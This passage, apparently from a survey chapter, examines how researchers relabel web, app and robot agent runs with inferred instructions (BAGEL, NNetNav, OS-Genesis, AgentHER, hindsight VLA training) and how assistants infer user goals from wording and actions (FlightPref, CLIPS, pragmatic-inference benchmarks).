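Repeating the cycle also affects which tasks remain. In the restaurant example, suppose the labeler chooses each of the three requests with the probability given by Bayes' theorem. If the first run happens to book Umi, the labeler writes "Book a table at Umi" 49 percent of the time. The agent carries out whichever request it gets, and the labeler guesses again from the new booking. Statisticians call this process Gibbs sampling. After enough rounds, the three requests appear in the same proportions as in the labeler's prior, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, whatever the first booking was. Exploration can therefore show which tasks are possible on a site, but the longer the cycle runs, the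 more the mix of tasks depends on what the labeler expected people to want. BAGEL stops as soon as the judge accepts a pair, so the effect is only partial in practice.

The finished examples differed from the test requests. Every flight that BAGEL booked was in December, while the dates in the test requests were much more evenly spread. For searches of scientific papers, the labeler wrote questions such as "What are the different approaches for computing graph similarity?" The test questions required specific numbers as answers, and the agent got none of them right with or without examples. Murty and colleagues suggest that even a little information about real requests would help.

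*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explored 20 websites, including Amazon and GitHub. Each exploration starts with a description of an invented user, whose task the explorer simulates. After every four actions, the labeler writes an instruction for the run so far, and another prompt scores how well the run carries it out. If the score is low, the system abandons the run. In a smaller trial, this rule ended more than 60 percent of explorations within 16 actions.

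The method produced over 10,000 examples. The researchers tested a small Llama model on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of shops, forums and similar sites. Training on the examples from those sites raised the model's success rate from 1.0 to 16.3 percent.

Murty and colleagues distinguish plausible instructions from feasible ones. A model that has seen only a site's front page can write a plausible instruction, such as deleting the first post in a forum, but the site may not allow it. The model also would not produce an instruction about Eric Bailey's contributions to a software project, because his name appears only deeper in the site. An instruction written after the run is "feasible by definition", since the agent has just carried it out. This is an advantage, but it concerns only whether the instruction can be fulfilled, so an instruction to switch a site to Norwegian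 and back would qualify too.

The researchers nevertheless prompt the labeler to guess "the instruction the user gave". There was no user, and some of the behavior the labeler has to explain came from the researchers' own rules. They required the explorer to take at least four actions "to generate an interesting task" and, on live booking and flight sites, to select the dates January 1 to January 3, 2025. A labeler could easily infer from such a run that a user wanted a New Year trip.

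### From one click to a larger aim

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from individual actions rather than whole runs. A script clicks, types and scrolls through an app or website, saving the screen before and after each action. GPT-4o describes the step, for example "click the dropdown to display options", then proposes a larger task it could be part of, such as "configure application settings". It then attempts that task from the beginning, and the attempt is graded from 1 to 5 using another prompt. Attempts with higher grades appear more often in training.

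One click is very weak evidence of an aim. Opening a menu can be a step in almost any task in an app, so the click is about equally likely under many of them, and the model chooses based on its prior. "Configure application settings" is also an odd request, because people want specific changes, such as larger text or fewer notifications. Any change of settings would fulfil the generated instruction, so GPT-4o has to invent the actual goal while it carries out the task.

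When the agent attempts the task afresh, it reads the instruction before it acts, as it would with a real user, so the developer no longer has to write an instruction to match aimless clicking. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the best agent trained this way completed 17.4 percent of tasks. The same model completed only 9.8 percent when trained on tasks that GPT-4o had generated from example tasks and an app's opening screen.

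Sun and colleagues then made a comparison that seems to favor generated tasks over human ones. They had GPT-4o attempt 500 tasks that people had written for similar phone apps, and trained agents on the results. Agents trained on the same number of OS-Genesis tasks did better. The researchers suggest that some human tasks didn't suit the state of the app and that GPT-4o misread what some of the writers intended.

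Both explanations are about the executor. A request to delete emails from a sender who never wrote leads to a poor demonstration, even if the person was serious. The comparison shows that generated tasks are easier for a model to demonstrate, but not that they are closer to what people ask for. When people both wrote and carried out the tasks, their runs made better training data than OS-Genesis's, which provided a little over 80 percent of the human runs' benefit.

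### Finding a task that a failed run completed

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, started from failures. A deliberately weak agent, GPT-3.5, produced 3,000 failed runs on WebArena and 5,000 on ToolBench, a set of tasks that require online tools. Each run then goes through four stages:

1. A failure detector sorts the run into one of six types, such as "incomplete" or "constraint violation". It discards runs with nothing worth saving and runs with serious errors, such as made-up observations.
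2. An outcome extractor lists what the run achieved and which facts it turned up.
3. GPT-4o mini reads the list and writes a new request that would make the run a complete success. A second model, Qwen2.5 72B, checks the request against the whole run. Each model states its confidence, and a request normally needs at least 0.5 from both. GPT-4o mini has up to three tries.
4. A script turns the accepted pairs into training data. Some of this data teaches the agent that the run suits the new request better than the old one.

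The system found an acceptable request for 71.5 percent of the WebArena failures. A small Qwen model trained only on 500 successful runs completed 17.8 percent of new WebArena tasks, and adding the relabeled failures raised this to 26.5 percent. Pairing runs with random requests instead gave 20.4 percent, so roughly 30 percent of the gain does not seem to depend on having the right request.

Three doctoral students checked a sample of the new requests by answering the question "Does the trajectory constitute a correct and complete demonstration of the hindsight prompt?" Their agreement was high. On WebArena, they rated 97.1 percent of the accepted requests valid (133 of 137), compared with 38.7 percent of the rejected ones (12 of 31).

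They judged only whether the run fulfilled the new request. They didn't see the original request, so they couldn't tell how far the new one had moved from it, and nobody asked them whether a person would want the result or phrase the request that way. The Qwen model is likewise prompted to check only whether the run supports every claim in the request. GPT-4o mini is instructed to make the request natural and plausible, but no other model or person checks whether it has. The 97.1 percent is therefore comparable to the 86 percent of GPT-4's descriptions that fitted the web runs in Berkovitch and colleagues' study, not to the 44 percent that matched the recorded task.

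A more basic difference from guessing the task behind a web run is that the original request is known. As the restaurant example showed, once we have the instruction, the output adds no information about what the person wanted, as long as the agent saw only the instruction. The new request therefore describes somebody else, who would have been happy with what the agent did, and is not an estimate of the original person's intent.

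Ding's introduction describes an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one priced just above the buyer's cap. Ding argues that the agent compared the suppliers properly, so the comparison is ideal training material for a reworded goal. The example doesn't include the new goal, but the obvious one would raise the cap.

The new instruction may use a figure that no one would have chosen. Suppose an agent told to find a supplier under $500 picks the cheapest one, at $512. Two others charge $540 and $575, and the rest charge more than $600. Both "find a supplier under $515" and "find a supplier under $600" fit the run. If the agent picks evenly among the suppliers that qualify, it picks the $512 one every time under the $515 cap and a third of the time under the $600 cap. The run by itself therefore favors $515 by three to one, just as the booking at Umi favored "Umi only".

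But buyers like round numbers. If 50 of them set a cap of $600 for every one who sets $515, the odds are 50 to 3 in favor of $600. An agent that always takes the cheapest supplier would choose the same one under either cap, so only the prior could distinguish the two caps. Telling a model to make the run a complete success doesn't favor either cap, because the run fully satisfies both. The question "Which of these seven suppliers is cheapest?" avoids the need to choose a cap, and people do ask it, although this buyer didn't.

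In Ding's two worked examples, the model drops constraints instead of changing them. One request was for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with vegan menus, open on Sundays after 9 pm, but the city had none. The new request drops the star and the late Sunday opening and asks for the city's highest-rated Italian restaurant that serves vegan food, with its score and hours. A traveler might plausibly type this. But the best reply to the original request would have been to say that no Italian restaurant in the city has a Michelin star, and perhaps to suggest this one as an alternative. The relabeled run gives the agent no practice at telling a user that a request can't be met.

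The other example suggests that the checks can miss problems with fulfilment too. The request was to list which of the user's open issues on a software project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them for recent updates and got eight. It then reported that there were eight open issues, all recently updated, and no stale ones. By that record, the other three were the stale issues the user had asked for.

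The new request was for all of the user's open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because the 11 issues had appeared during the run. But the agent's final summary still gives a count of eight and lists none of the issues. The run is now labeled a success in the training data, although its answer was wrong for the original request and is incomplete for the new one.

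Ding also grouped the requests by type. The relabeled ones covered 14 of 18 types, compared with 11 for the successful runs, and three types, including price-range comparisons, appeared only among the relabeled requests. These three may be common requests at which the agent usually fails, or failed runs may tend to produce results that fit them, whatever people ask for. Ding leaves to future work a comparison with human-written goals for the same runs. Even that would mainly show which goals are better for training, because the people writing them would also be fitting a goal to a finished run.

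*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a check that AgentHER lacks. After a model labels a failed run with a new task, the agent attempts that task from scratch and a grader marks the result. About half of the failures become passes. Since the model wrote each label to fit what the agent had already done, the other half must be due to poor labels, an unreliable agent or both.

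BREW has another model turn these runs into notes that the agent can look up, such as how to export a document as a PDF. The agent isn't trained on the runs themselves. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, adding the relabeled runs raised one agent's success rate from 56.8 to 61.7 percent. A note about which menu exports a file is useful whatever the next user wants, so it matters little whether anyone would have asked for the invented task.

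### Robot videos and a labeler that can decline

Robots have an even stronger need to learn from failure, because every attempt takes time on a physical machine. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabeled a robot's failures while it was still learning. Their starting point is a common training method in which the robot attempts the same instruction several times and earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

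advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are 0 and the robot learns nothing from them.

Suppose a robot is told to "put the green container in the bowl" but keeps reaching for a roll of tape. When the average reward for a group of attempts is below 0.8, the system picks one failed attempt at random. A model that can interpret video receives the recording and a list of the objects in the scene, and outputs either a short command describing what the robot did or "Nothing". The same model then checks whether each attempt in the group completed the new command, scoring "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "unsure" as 0.5.

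All attempts in a group must share one new command, because the advantages compare attempts with each other, and the comparison would be meaningless if each attempt had its own task. Suppose the command is "put the tape in the bowl", and of eight attempts, three succeed, four fail and one is unclear. The mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation 0.46, so the advantages are about 1.2 for the successes, −0.9 for the failures and 0.1 for the unclear attempt. The robot learned nothing about the green container from this group, but it now learns which movements get an object into the bowl. Judging all the attempts again also limits the damage from a made-up command, since few attempts will have completed it.

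The robot was following the old command when it moved, so training on the new command requires a correction. The exact correction divides the probability of each action under the new command by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. Like the restaurant booking example, this compares two instructions that could have led to the same output. The median product was about two in a trillion, so the robot would hardly ever have made exactly these movements under the new command. The labels may still describe the movements well, because small differences at each step multiply quickly. But such extreme products make training unstable, so Xu and colleagues correct each step separately and accept a small bias.

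On a real robot arm, the initial success rate with the green container was zero. After 160 attempts, the robot succeeded 56 percent of the time with relabeling and 22 percent with ordinary training. Each figure comes from a single training run. If each test consisted of 32 attempts, as the published settings suggest, the robot succeeded 18 times with relabeling and 7 times with ordinary training. The simulated results are more reliable because they average four training runs on each of four sets of tasks. In simulation, relabeling needed 6 training steps to reach the level that ordinary training reached after about 30.

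The options "Nothing" and "unsure" are included because a model that has to describe a video will nearly always come up with something, as the backward models did for web pages. When Xu and colleagues removed either option on one set of simulated tasks, the gains shrank. Removing "Nothing" turned attempts in which the robot sat idle into false successes, and removing "unsure" gave unclear videos definite rewards that could be wrong.

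However, "unsure" offers limited protection, because an unclear attempt can get the same advantage as a clear success. If seven attempts fail and the eighth is unclear, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6. A clear success would have exactly the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the halved reward. The system drops groups whose average reward is very low, which may remove some of these cases.

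"Nothing" also has a narrow meaning. The prompt defines interesting behavior as visible contact between the gripper and an object, so the option rules out idle robots but not pointless ones. In one published example, the robot failed to put a plate on the stove, and the label became "move the bowl to the left side of the table". It's hard to imagine who would want that. Other methods in this area also reject runs and labels on grounds other than whether anyone would want the result:

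| Method | What it rejects | Original task in training |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | instructions that the run doesn't fit | none existed |
| NNetNav | the same, checked every four actions | none existed |
| OS-Genesis | nothing outright, but poor attempts appear less often | none existed |
| AgentHER | badly flawed runs and unsupported requests | only as a worse fit for the run |
| Learning from Hindsight | attempts without visible contact | yes, with its own reward |

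A developer could also let the labeler decline runs that are easy to describe but that nobody would ask for. Asking a model who might want the result probably wouldn't be enough, since it could usually invent someone. The developer would need to test this option, for example by mixing recordings of people pursuing their own aims with recordings of random clicking and counting how many of each the labeler declines.

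### When labels only have to teach a skill

There is a good case for Xu and colleagues' labels even if nobody wanted the tape in the bowl, because the robot still trains on the green container and a person still decides whether each attempt succeeded. The relabeled commands give it extra practice at gripping, lifting and placing, much like the extra goals in hindsight experience replay. Adding an unwanted command does little harm if the wanted one stays in training with its own reward.

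The labels have to describe what happened. In one simulation, a robot had to close a microwave and at first never succeeded. Relabeling gave it commands such as "Put the mug inside the microwave" and even "Pull the microwave door open", the opposite of the task, and its success rate eventually reached 94 percent. When Xu and colleagues then shuffled the new commands across groups, leaving the movements and rewards unchanged, the success rate fell to 0 percent.

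Shuffling did far less damage in other studies. The navigation agents that Zhu and colleagues trained on directions for the wrong routes kept about half their gain. In the BAGEL study, an agent that used tools to answer questions scored 42.2 with correctly paired examples and 41.4 with shuffled ones. This is probably because those agents had another way to learn what instructions mean. The navigation agents finished their training on correct human directions, and BAGEL's language model could already interpret the questions and mainly needed examples of how the tools worked. The microwave robot began with no successes at its task, so for a time it had almost nothing to learn from except the relabeled commands.

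Labels can also be useful when they are partly wrong. In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a simple grid world to follow commands such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", which name an object's size, shade, color and type. They relabeled the agent's failures and deliberately corrupted the labels. When each of the four features had a 50 percent chance of being wrong, only about 6 percent of labels were entirely correct, but the agent still performed 80 percent as well as it did with perfect labels. On average, labels still had two features right, and fewer than two were needed to identify an object.

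Cideron and colleagues also found that their labeler couldn't write commands like "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the red ball or the blue key". A run that ends with the blue key fulfils the second command, but nothing in it shows that the red ball would have done as well. The label will be "pick the blue key", which is too narrow in the same way as "Book a table at Umi". Cideron and colleagues suggest showing the labeler several runs with the same goal. Xu and colleagues' robot produces such groups all the time, but the system writes each new command from a single attempt.

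Even for teaching skills, relabeling doesn't work with every training method. Xu and colleagues adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, a method designed for language models, so that the robot imitated each relabeled attempt. After 20 training steps, it succeeded 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for ordinary training and 29.1 percent for their own method. The methods differed in several ways, and the original designers might have adapted theirs differently. Still, the result shows that training on relabeled failures can lead to a much lower success rate than training without relabeling.

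The defence is weaker for web agents. BAGEL, NNetNav and OS-Genesis have no original task to keep, so the generated instructions are the only requests in their training examples. AgentHER's WebArena data combines 500 successful runs with 2,144 relabeled ones, so about four in five of the requests it presents as fulfilled were written to fit a failed run. Benchmarks show that an agent trained on this data learns to operate websites well. But the agent also learns what requests look like and how much they leave unspecified, and the labels are a poor guide to both. Benchmarks like WebArena are unlikely to reveal this problem, because their tasks are explicit and have results that a program can check.

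Relabeled tasks would be even more misleading if a developer treated them as a record of demand. Suppose 1,000 buyers asked for a supplier under $500 and the agent missed the cap for 400 of them. Raising the cap in those 400 tasks to match the results would produce a log that wrongly showed 400 buyers willing to pay more. Relabeled tasks would also make too easy a test, because an agent has already completed every one of them and the requests that agents can't yet handle would be missing. Developers can avoid both mistakes by storing the original request with each relabeled run, since a failed run, unlike a web page, started with a request.

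## Assistants that infer the goal behind an instruction

When a log contains the original request, an assistant faces the reverse of the labeler's problem. It has the words and must infer what the person wanted, including what she left unsaid. Several assistants do this with an explicit speaker model, and comparing them with versions that lack one measures fairly directly what the speaker model adds.

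### What the wording adds to the choice

A traveler looks at three flights and says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." An assistant that only follows instructions would book it and learn nothing about her preferences. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, wanted an assistant that would also learn enough about her to choose her next flight without asking. Her choice is evidence of what she likes, because the flight must suit her better than the other two. Her wording is also evidence. If the JetBlue flight was also the most expensive, her choice might mean that she likes expensive flights, but then she could have said "the expensive one", so her wording suggests that she cares about the airline.

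Their model represents a person's preferences as eight weights, together called θ, on features such as airline, price and number of stops. The listener applies Bayes' theorem to a speaker with two motives:

S(u | θ) = α × p_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ)

Here p_action is the probability that she would use the words *u* to get the best flight on today's list, and p_reward is the probability that she would use them to describe her tastes in general. The weight α measures how much she cares about today's booking alone, and the researchers set it to 0.5.

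Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the only nonstop one, and the traveler is equally likely to be a JetBlue loyalist or someone who hates changing planes. Either would want this flight, and "JetBlue" and "nonstop" identify it equally well, so p_action is 0.5 for both words. But when describing her tastes, a loyalist might say "JetBlue" 90 percent of the time, and the other traveler might say it 10 percent of the time. The probability of hearing "JetBlue" is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 from the loyalist and 0.30 from the other traveler. After hearing "JetBlue", the listener infers a 70 percent chance that she is a loyalist, up from 50 percent based on the flight alone.

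To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a booking game. One player received a random set of preferences and described the flight she wanted from a list of three. The other player, acting as the assistant, tried to book it. Each game had six rounds with new flights, and the pair earned more if the assistant could guess correctly without asking for another message. The resulting FlightPref dataset has 2,568 messages from 813 games. Some messages help only with the current list ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others would help with any list ("anything but american").

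The researchers then gave the messages to their model and checked how often its estimate of the preferences picked the right flight from 1,000 new sets of three:

| What the listener used | Right flight on new lists |
|---|---|
| only which flight the message pointed to | 52.8% |
| only what the message said about preferences | 57.8% |
| both | 59.1% |

Random guessing would score about 33 percent, and a listener that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest would score 60.2 percent. Adding the wording to the flight raised the score by 6.3 points, while adding the flight to the wording raised it by only 1.3. This balance shifted during a game, as people tended to mention their strongest preferences and then repeat them, while each new flight gave information about all eight features.

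Someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue or may just need a phrase that fits one flight, and it is often hard to tell which. The listener would have scored 62.9 percent if it had always used the more reliable of the two sources in each round.

These figures come from favorable conditions. The researchers tested on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. They also assigned the preferences at random, so a listener that considered all preferences equally likely had exactly the right prior. Some players had to want expensive flights, whereas real travelers mostly prefer to pay less.

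The result is consistent with the calculation for the restaurant booking, where the agent's choice of Umi added nothing once the request was known. The flight in this game is evidence about the traveler because it is the one she meant, and she chose it herself after seeing the list. A developer who stores requests but not the options on the screen loses this evidence.

### When people instruct and when they describe

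Sumers and colleagues studied the same two motives by asking when people give an instruction ("take the spotted red mushroom") and when they describe what is good or bad ("blue mushrooms are bad"). In their model, a speaker chooses whatever will earn the listener the most, where the value of an utterance is

(1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward later

and H, the horizon, is the number of choices the listener will make. If H is 1, only the mushrooms in view matter, and an instruction works best. As H grows, a description becomes more valuable because it also applies to mushrooms that the speaker can't see.

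In the experiment, 99 people acted as foraging guides and each advised 28 tourists. Each tourist visited one visible patch of mushrooms and then none, one or three unknown patches. Nearly all the guides (96 of 99) used both instructions and descriptions. They favored instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for the others. They chose their messages from menus, so the experiment shows what people decide to convey but not how they would phrase it.

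A model that labels a single run will nearly always write an instruction for one occasion, such as "Book a table at Umi". A person who expects the assistant to book many dinners might say "I don't eat fish", which a model could hardly infer from one booking at a steakhouse. Training data made from single runs will therefore probably contain few of the standing preferences that people give an assistant they plan to keep using.

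### Combining an instruction with what the person is doing

People often give ambiguous instructions because their actions make the meaning clear. "Can you hold that door?" doesn't say which door, but the speaker is walking toward one of them. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that uses both sources. In their main test, a simulated person and a robot share a grid with locked doors, colored keys and four gems. The person wants one of the gems, and the robot has to work out which and help her get it. CLIPS does this in four steps:

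1. For each gem, it computes a joint plan, meaning what the person and the robot would each do to reach that gem at low cost.
2. It calculates how likely the person's moves so far are under each plan, assuming that she acts fairly efficiently.
3. It calculates how likely her words are under each plan. To do this, it takes a few important actions from the plan, such as handing over a key, and turns them into formal commands. A language model then estimates how likely her sentence is as a way of putting each command.
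4. It combines these probabilities by Bayes' theorem and picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the gems she might want.

Made-up numbers show why two weak clues can be worth much more than one. Suppose the four gems are equally likely at first, and the person walks a few steps and asks for "the red key":

| Gem | Chance of her steps | Chance of her words | Product | Posterior |
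|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 69% |
| green | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 11% |
| blue | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 17% |
| red | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 3% |

The yellow gem would have a 40 percent probability based on her steps alone, tied with the green one, and 43 percent based on her words alone, tied with the blue one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 such problems and showed the same problems to 100 people, 15 problems each. In the results below, precision falls with each wrong choice of helpful action, and recall falls with each good one missed:

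| Who inferred the goal | Probability given to the right gem | Precision of help | Recall of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| people | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| literal reading of the words | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Guessing would give the right gem a probability of 0.25, so the person's actions were almost useless without her words. CLIPS's judgments about the goal also correlated closely with people's (r = 0.93). GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images, did worst, but it saw only the last frame of each scene and is long out of date.

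When a person asked for one red key but needed two to reach her gem, the literal reader fetched one. CLIPS fetched both because it inferred what the key was for. A second set of 25 problems took place in a simulated home. In one, a person put three plates on the table and asked for forks and knives without saying how many, so the right answer was three of each. Across the 25 problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

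So a speaker model can recover wishes that the speaker left unstated, if it can connect her words to a plan. But the researchers designed the problems themselves, and the simulated person followed a joint plan of the kind that CLIPS assumes. The problems also had only four possible gems and at most 12 household goals, so CLIPS could check every possibility in turn. That would take far too long for the range of things people ask an ordinary assistant to do.

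CLIPS ignores the robot's own actions when it infers the person's goal. Otherwise, a robot that had not yet moved might infer from its own idleness that the person wanted a gem she could reach alone. A model that relabels an agent's log can make a similar mistake if it treats the agent's detours as what the user wanted.

### Mistaking an action for a lesson

The main objection to this approach is that a speaker model helps only if it is right about the speaker. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to assume that a person is teaching ("pedagogic") when she is merely acting ("literal"), or the reverse.

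In one example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and tries to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who is just walking takes each half the time, while a person who is teaching the robot always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is just walking assigns a probability of 2/3 to a ban, because a ban makes the pavement twice as likely. A robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain of a ban, and it is wrong if the person was just walking and the grass was allowed.

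Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, U. Writing the person first and the robot's assumption second, it is

U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, acting) ≥ U(acting, acting) ≥ U(acting, teaching)

A robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, whether that person is teaching or just acting. An ordinary actor therefore does at least as well with a robot that expects ordinary action as with one that expects teaching. A teacher does at least as well with that first robot as the ordinary actor does, because she chooses her actions to suit it. So treating a teacher as an ordinary actor never gives a lower payoff than treating an ordinary actor as a teacher.

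The proof shows only that expecting ordinary action has the better worst case. Whether it is also better on average depends on how people behave. Suppose the four payoffs, in order, are 100, 60, 59 and 58, which fits the ranking. A robot that expects ordinary action gets at least 59, while one that expects teaching gets at least 58. But the first robot loses 40 points when the person turns out to be teaching, and the second loses only 1 point when she isn't. If most people were teaching, it would be better on average to expect teaching.

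Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people moving through a colored grid toward a goal. Each of three colors could be safe or carry a point penalty, so a robot had eight possible sets of rules to choose from. Some participants earned points only from their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus, and they often looped over safe tiles to make the rules obvious.

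As the proof predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they were just acting gave worse results than the opposite mistake. More surprisingly, the robot that assumed ordinary action did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference could be chance. The teaching model came from earlier research, used settings chosen to match these same recordings, and easily outperformed the other model in simulations with ideal teachers. Real teachers were less consistent. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of them, whereas the model of ordinary action was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the people who were just acting. In a simulated population with that 70 percent share, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 percent, while the other robot's accuracy barely changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people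 must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models of people predicted the teachers' moves far better, but a robot using it was no better at inferring the rules. They also proved that a model that predicts behavior better can be worse at inferring its causes.

Their numbers can be illustrated with nine people asking for a flight. Three want a cheap one; two of them say "the cheapest" and one says "a good one". Six want a fast one; four of them say "the quickest" and two say "a good one". An accurate speaker model has the fast group saying "a good one" a third of the time, and an inaccurate one has them saying it two-thirds of the time. Only "a good one" is ambiguous. If the listener thinks both wishes are equally common, the accurate model gives even odds for that phrase, while the inaccurate model gives two-to-one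 odds for the fast flight. The inaccurate model's odds match the actual requests, since two of the three people who said "a good one" wanted a fast flight.

The inaccurate model does better here because its error happens to cancel the error in the prior, which treated both goals as equally likely when twice as many people wanted a fast flight as a cheap one. With the right prior, the accurate model would also give two to one. When relabeling, a developer therefore needs to test whether the speaker model and the prior together recover what people wanted, not just whether the speaker model produces realistic requests.

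Sumers and colleagues responded to Milli and Dragan's warning by having the listener infer the speaker's horizon, meaning how far ahead the speaker was planning. In the mushroom experiment, a literal listener would have earned an average of 0.79 on future patches, and two listeners that assumed the same horizon for every speaker would have earned 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that inferred the horizon from each message would have earned 0.94. This was slightly more than the 0.93 for a listener that knew the horizon the experimenters had set, apparently because the speakers didn't always plan as far ahead as the experimenters' instructions implied. However, the listener that inferred the horizon could assume that every message was an attempt to help, so it was unsure only about the horizon.

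### Outputs that nobody meant as messages

Most of the outputs that developers relabel weren't meant to tell a labeler anything. A shopper who buys a headset isn't trying to communicate with anyone. The woman who wrote the kettle paragraph was writing for kettle owners, and she mentioned two rinses so that they would rinse twice, not to signal that a request for the paragraph should specify the number of rinses.

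Suppose a shop sells the same headset in black and white at one price. Of the shoppers who would accept a black one, 10 percent insist on black and 90 percent don't mind and pick a color at random. If a shopper buys black without meaning to signal a preference, the probability that she insisted on it is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or 18 percent. A labeler that treats the purchase as a message assumes that someone who didn't mind would have bought white to make that clear, so it concludes that anyone who buys black must insist on it. It therefore writes "Buy the black headset" for every black purchase, which is wrong more than four times in five.

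Language models may not reason this way when they write overly narrow labels. They may just copy what is on the page, but the effect is the same.

Learning from outputs is still possible. The calculation for the booking at Umi treats the choice of restaurant as a result of what the person asked for, without assuming that anyone was trying to reveal the request. CLIPS also treats the person's steps as ordinary efficient movement and only her words as communication. A labeler can follow the same rule. When a person addressed words to the agent, it should consider how else she might have worded them. It should consider alternative actions only as things she might have done for her own purposes.

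### How well language models infer what people mean

Most relabeling has no explicit speaker model, so the developer relies on what the language model has learned about how people talk. Tests of pragmatic inference give some idea of how justified that reliance is.

Models now do about as well as people on short written scenarios with a known answer. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested models on 520 questions about irony, indirect requests, polite lies, metaphors and remarks that break Grice's maxims. Adding a summary of Grice's theory to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 9.6 percentage points and took GPT-4o past the human average. Just naming the theory helped larger models a little, so they evidently had some of the ability already but didn't always use it. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), larger models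 came closer to people's interpretations than smaller ones, which were weak on some kinds of implied meaning.

Training can help too. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to reason about what else a speaker would have said if she had meant something different, the central idea of the rational speech act model. This raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on three tests by 5.5 points, to within a point of human accuracy on each. Overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15 on one test, and missed intentions fell from 40 to 22, but the number of inferences unsupported by the text did not fall. Those are the more worrying error for a labeler, which already tends to infer intentions that nobody had.

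Language models may be better at interpreting people's words than at choosing words that people would use. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested both abilities with a party game. A speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale such as hot to cold and gives a clue, like "early winter" for 70. A listener then guesses the number. As listeners, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their guesses varied less than people's.

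The speaking test compared clues from the model Qwen3 32B with clues from people. It also included a version in which Qwen chose among 32 candidate clues by simulating a listener, much as the pragmatic speaker did with route directions. The figures are the average distance between the guess and the number, so lower is better:

| Who wrote the clue | People guessing | Qwen3 32B guessing |
|---|---|---|
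| Qwen, answering directly | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, reasoning first | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning and simulating a listener | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| people | 9.0 | 9.9 |

Simulating a listener helped both Qwen and human guessers. But Qwen guessed better from its own clues than from people's, while human guessers did better with the human clues. The human clues may have had an advantage, because the researchers had picked the best of several for at least part of the study. A developer who used Qwen to rank the wordings by clarity would have gotten the wrong order for human readers.

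### Whether models can drop a wrong inference

A speaker can cancel an implied meaning without contradicting what they literally said. For example, "I ate some of the cookies" implies that some are left, but the speaker can add "in fact all of them" without contradiction. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) collects 271 remarks with an implied meaning, each followed by something that cancels or weakens that meaning. In one, a friend who has offered to help hears "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks", and then "Though they must have gotten around to it by now."

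The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognizing what "some" implies and at filling in unstated causes in news articles. Models struggled to do better than chance on implied meanings from real conversations. They also lagged behind people at revising their beliefs after an implied meaning was cancelled, mostly on natural examples. Models often identified the implied meaning without seeing the context or the remark, so they must have relied on what is generally plausible. A labeler that does the same will write intents that look right whether or not the output supports them.

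A speaker can also show over time that listeners shouldn't infer much beyond her words. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), models built block structures for two partners. Both partners sometimes left out a color or a number, as in "stack three blocks". The missing detail always matched the previous structure with Pragmatic Pia, but in only 4 of 12 cases with Literal Lisa, as feedback after each attempt revealed.

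When the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4, they gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions and stayed confident about her complete ones. Confidence dropped by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, and it dropped more for people than for any model. The models changed their behavior less reliably. On trials where the usual inference was likely to fail, Claude still followed it 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 79 percent and Gemini 70 percent.

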